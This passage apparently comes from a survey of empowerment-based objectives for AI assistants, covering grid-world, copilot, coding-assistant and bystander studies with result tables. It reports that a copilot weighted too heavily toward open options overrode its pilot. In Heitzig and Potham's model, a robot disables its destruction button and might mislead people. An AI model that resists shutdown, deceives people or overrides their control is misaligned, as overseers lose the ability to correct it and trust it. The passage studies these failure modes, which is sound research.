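Suppose someone can reliably reach any of four rooms. An observer who doesn't know which way they went faces four equally likely rooms, or 2 bits of uncertainty. An observer who does know has no uncertainty, so empowerment is 2 − 0 = 2 bits. Closing two of the rooms reduces it to 1 bit. If a faulty lift instead takes the person to one of the four rooms at random, knowing which button they pressed still leaves 2 bits of uncertainty, so empowerment is 2 − 2 = 0, although they may visit every room.

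When all options are reliable, empowerment is the logarithm of their number, so it ranks menus in the same order as Pattanaik and Xu's counting rule and has the same faults. For example, a menu of today's fish and yesterday's fish scores 1 bit, the same as a menu of fish and meat.

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, trained assistants to increase a person's empowerment. They added it to whatever other reward the assistant had:

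reward = ordinary reward + *c* × the person's empowerment

The weight *c* sets how much empowerment counts. In Du and colleagues' first test, a simulated person stood in a grid, boxed in by blocks that only the assistant could move. The assistant didn't know where the person wanted to go. They compared the empowerment method with goal inference, in which the assistant guesses the destination from the person's movements. The table gives the results of 100 trials in which four blocks surrounded the person at the centre of the grid.

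| Assistant's method | Person reached the goal | Average steps when they did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal inference, two candidates including the right one | 100% | 2.6 |
| Goal inference, two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Goal inference, every space a candidate | 50% | 2.3 |
| Empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

Goal inference failed when the assistant pushed a block onto the person's true destination. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new information, and neither of them moved again. The empowerment assistant avoided this but took longer because it cleared paths the person didn't need. It helped with an instrumental motive, reaching a goal the assistant doesn't know.

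Twenty people then tried to land a simulated spacecraft with a copilot that could override their controls. Computing true empowerment was too slow, so Du and colleagues roughly approximated it by the spread of the craft's final positions over ten random simulations. People landed successfully in 33 percent of attempts with the empowering copilot and 17 percent with an otherwise similar one. They also reported more control over the craft with the empowering copilot (4.7 versus 3.6 on a seven-point scale), but that difference wasn't significant after correction for the number of questions.

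When *c*, the weight on keeping options open, was too high, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered, because landing gives up every other place the craft could have gone. A system that puts too much weight on open options will stop a person from choosing one.

### Counting only the options people use

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, replaced the maximum with what they call effective empowerment. This is the mutual information between a person's actions and later states when the person behaves as they normally do. Their system learns to predict the future twice, once with knowledge of the person's latest action and once without it, and compares the predictions:

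influence = average of log₂ [P(later state | action) / P(later state)]

If knowing which door someone took raises the probability of the right room from ¼ to 1, the influence is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The assistant's objective adds up this influence over time, giving later moments less weight.

The change matters for options that people never use. The table shows the value of adding meat to a fish menu under each measure, when the diner has no bonus *b* and the system can't observe the diner's mood.

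| Chance of a fish mood | Value to the diner | Empowerment | Effective empowerment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 3 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 90% | 0.6 | 1 bit | 0.47 bits |
| 100% | 0 | 1 bit | 0 bits |

Effective empowerment, like option value, falls as the diner becomes more predictable. It is zero for someone who always orders fish, even if that person would pay 1 to have meat on the menu. It therefore leaves out *b*, while ordinary empowerment would reward open options whether or not the diner has *b*.

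Myers and colleagues tested their method in *Overcooked*, a cooperative cooking game, with a simulated partner trained by imitation instead of a real person. In a cramped kitchen, the team scored 91 with their method, compared with 69 when the assistant moved at random, 39 when it inferred a reward and 5 with Du's method. Their method also scored highest in two other kitchens, but by fewer points (72 against 60 for the next best, and 8.4 against 6.0).

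They also proved a link between effective empowerment and reward. If the assistant looks far enough ahead,

√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β / e) × average reward

where β measures how reliably the person pursues their goals and e is about 2.72. The proof assumes that any state can eventually be reached and that people's possible goals are spread evenly over all states. The second assumption amounts to extreme taste uncertainty. The result concerns the average over all those goals, so it doesn't protect a person whose one goal requires giving up other options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who want a child. Parents have fewer places to go on holiday, and an assistant shouldn't discourage them from having children for that reason.

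### An assistant that stops before a decision

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025), Ellis, Myers and colleagues adapted the idea to language models that suggest code. They cut existing programs at random points and had a language model estimate how predictable the text after each cut was. They then trained the assistant to suggest the longest predictable stretch and stop, so that it writes the routine parts and leaves the next real decision to the programmer. In the version they tested on people, each training example ended before the estimated probability of the whole stretch fell below 1 in 16.

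Eighteen programmers tried this assistant and an untrained one whose suggestions had a length limit, without knowing which was which.

| | Trained to empower | Length limit only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Would enjoy using it more | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

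The method is meant to serve choice autonomy, but people may have preferred the empowering assistant because its shorter, less frequent suggestions were less of a nuisance. Comparing it with an assistant that made equally short and infrequent suggestions at random points would help test this. The method also favours whatever a language model can easily predict, which may not suit a programmer who wants to do something unusual.

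### Power over many goals

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, measure how many goals a person could reach and how reliably. If C(g) is the person's chance of reaching goal g, then

power = log₂ Σ C(g)²

Squaring the chances gives more weight to outcomes a person can reliably bring about. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂ (1 + 1) = 1 bit. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four different possible outcomes in total, has log₂ (4 × ¼) = 0 bits.

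In a small proof-of-concept simulation with one layout, a person stood behind a locked door that only a robot could open. The robot didn't know where the person wanted to go. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way.

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) derive a similar measure from axioms and show that, unlike empowerment, it doesn't always favour longer menus. They assume that people make more mistakes when there are more options. If β measures how accurately someone chooses, their chance of picking the option they want from *k* is e^β / (e^β + *k* − 1), and the best menu has about e^β − 1 options, or about six when β = 2. At that β, a menu of 6 gives 1.09 bits of power and a menu of 24 gives only 0.50, whereas empowerment would rise from 2.6 to 4.6 bits. The model therefore covers only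 choice overload that comes from mistakes.

The measure also supports reversibility. Suppose a person gives the wrong order 10 percent of the time, the order can't be undone, and each step of delay reduces its value by 1 percent. Heitzig and Potham calculate that a robot should then ask for confirmation once. By their formula, one request raises the person's score for getting what they want from 0.89 to 0.96. A second request would lower the score slightly because it adds delay and more chances for error.

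However, a robot that believes its help gives people power has a reason to keep itself running. In most versions of Heitzig and Potham's model, the robot leaves its pause button working but disables the button that would destroy it, even if someone would rather have no robot. The robot might also mislead people about how others will behave if false beliefs helped them coordinate.

### Whose options count

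An assistant that gives one person more options may leave another with fewer. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) put a user, an assistant and a bystander in small simulated grids and trained the assistant to help only the user. They counted the bystander as disempowered if the bystander's actions had less influence than they would with an assistant that moved at random.

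The assistant disempowered the bystander in 27 to 96 percent of layouts, depending on its abilities and objective. When it could move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps, it disempowered the bystander in 27 percent of layouts if it maximised the user's empowerment and in 96 percent if it inferred the user's goal. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise that made the goal harder to infer. Assistants that maximised empowerment also harmed the bystander in other ways. One stayed on the bystander's destination, and another left the bystander walled into a corner because freeing them would not help the user.

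Yang and colleagues also trained assistants on the sum of both people's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the bystander had lost out, the new objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. Heitzig and Potham score a group by adding up 2^(−power) over its members, where a lower total is better. They avoid a simple sum of power because it would let one person's gain offset another's loss. Under their formula, two people with 1 bit each have a total of ½ + ½ = 1. If one of them drops to 0 bits, that person alone contributes 1, so the total stays above 1 however much the other gains. This protection weakens with more people, unless the designer makes the formula penalize inequality more.

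### Penalties for closing things off

A more cautious approach is to give the system an ordinary task and penalise it for what it makes impossible along the way. Relative reachability, proposed by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues, penalises a system for making states harder to reach than they would otherwise have been. Attainable utility preservation, proposed by Alexander Turner and colleagues, penalises actions that change the system's ability to achieve a set of other goals.

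Suppose, in the example of the robot whose owner loses 1 for each step and 5 if it can't get back, that each building has ten places of interest, and that the locking door or the drop would cut the robot off from four of them. A reachability penalty of 1.25 per lost place then comes to 5. Adding this penalty to the number of steps, the robot rejects the locking door in the training building, at 4 + 5 = 9 against 6, and the drop in the new one, at 5 + 5 = 10 against 4. Unlike the learned penalty on doors, this penalty works in both buildings, because the robot recalculates it from each building's map. The reachability penalty is a modal reward, as Skalse and Abate define the term.

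The penalty goes wrong when some places matter more than others. If the locking door cut the robot off only from its starting point, the penalty would be 1.25. The total for the short route would then be 5.25, and the robot would take it, although its owner still loses 9 instead of 6. Losing access to four broom cupboards would add four times the penalty of losing the way home. A designer can give the way home more weight, but must know beforehand what matters to the owner.

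These penalties protect reversibility more than choice autonomy. Yang and colleagues point out that a state can remain reachable even when a person's actions no longer determine whether they reach it. A robot that opens every door on its own schedule keeps all the rooms accessible, but the person inside has no say in where they can go. Heitzig and Potham add that both penalties measure options from the system's point of view. A robot could shut someone in while keeping all its own routes open.

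### Assistance games

In an assistance game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set out in 2016, a person and an AI system work towards the same reward, but only the person knows what it is, so the system has to learn it from what the person does. Until the system has learned enough about the reward, it has a reason to leave options open.

Suppose a kitchen robot has fish for tomorrow and must decide whether to keep meat in stock too, which reduces the reward by 1. The robot assigns probability *q* to the diner wanting fish. Serving the dish the diner wants is worth 10, and serving fish to a diner who wants meat is worth 4. Keeping both dishes yields 10 − 1 = 9, and keeping only fish yields 10*q* + 4(1 − *q*) = 4 + 6*q*, so the robot should keep the meat as long as *q* is below ⅚. The benefit of keeping the meat is option value in Fisher's sense, and the robot gives it the correct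 weight, which empowerment does not. The robot also ignores yesterday's fish, since no candidate reward favours it.

The robot stops protecting the option once it is sure enough of the person's goal, which is a problem if it is wrong. Heitzig and Potham object that the approach requires a true reward that the system can identify, but people's goals change and may be impossible to infer from their behaviour. Du's grid shows what can happen when the true goal isn't among the candidates, although it uses goal inference, which is only a simple version of an assistance game.

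The two approaches can be combined. Ellis and colleagues describe empowerment as a special case of an assistance game, in which empowerment stands in for the unknown reward. Heitzig and Potham suggest weighting each goal in their formula by the probability that the person has it, and updating these probabilities as the system learns. Slow learning would keep the system close to pure empowerment, and a steady rate of forgetting would preserve some options for people whose tastes change.

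A system playing an assistance game can also act on a person's wish for fewer choices, which an empowerment objective would score as a loss. In the earlier example of work and a tempting story, adding the story raises the person's empowerment by 1 bit and makes them worse off by 5. The system could learn to remove the story, but only if its candidate rewards depend on the menu as well as on what the person picks from it.

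The same holds for someone who enjoys having options. If the kitchen robot is 90 percent sure the diner will want fish, it values dropping the meat at 9.4 and keeping it at 9, so it drops the meat. For a diner with a *b* of 1, keeping the meat is worth 10, so dropping it is a mistake. The diner's orders won't correct this mistake, so the robot would have to ask how much having meat available is worth to them on a day when they want fish.
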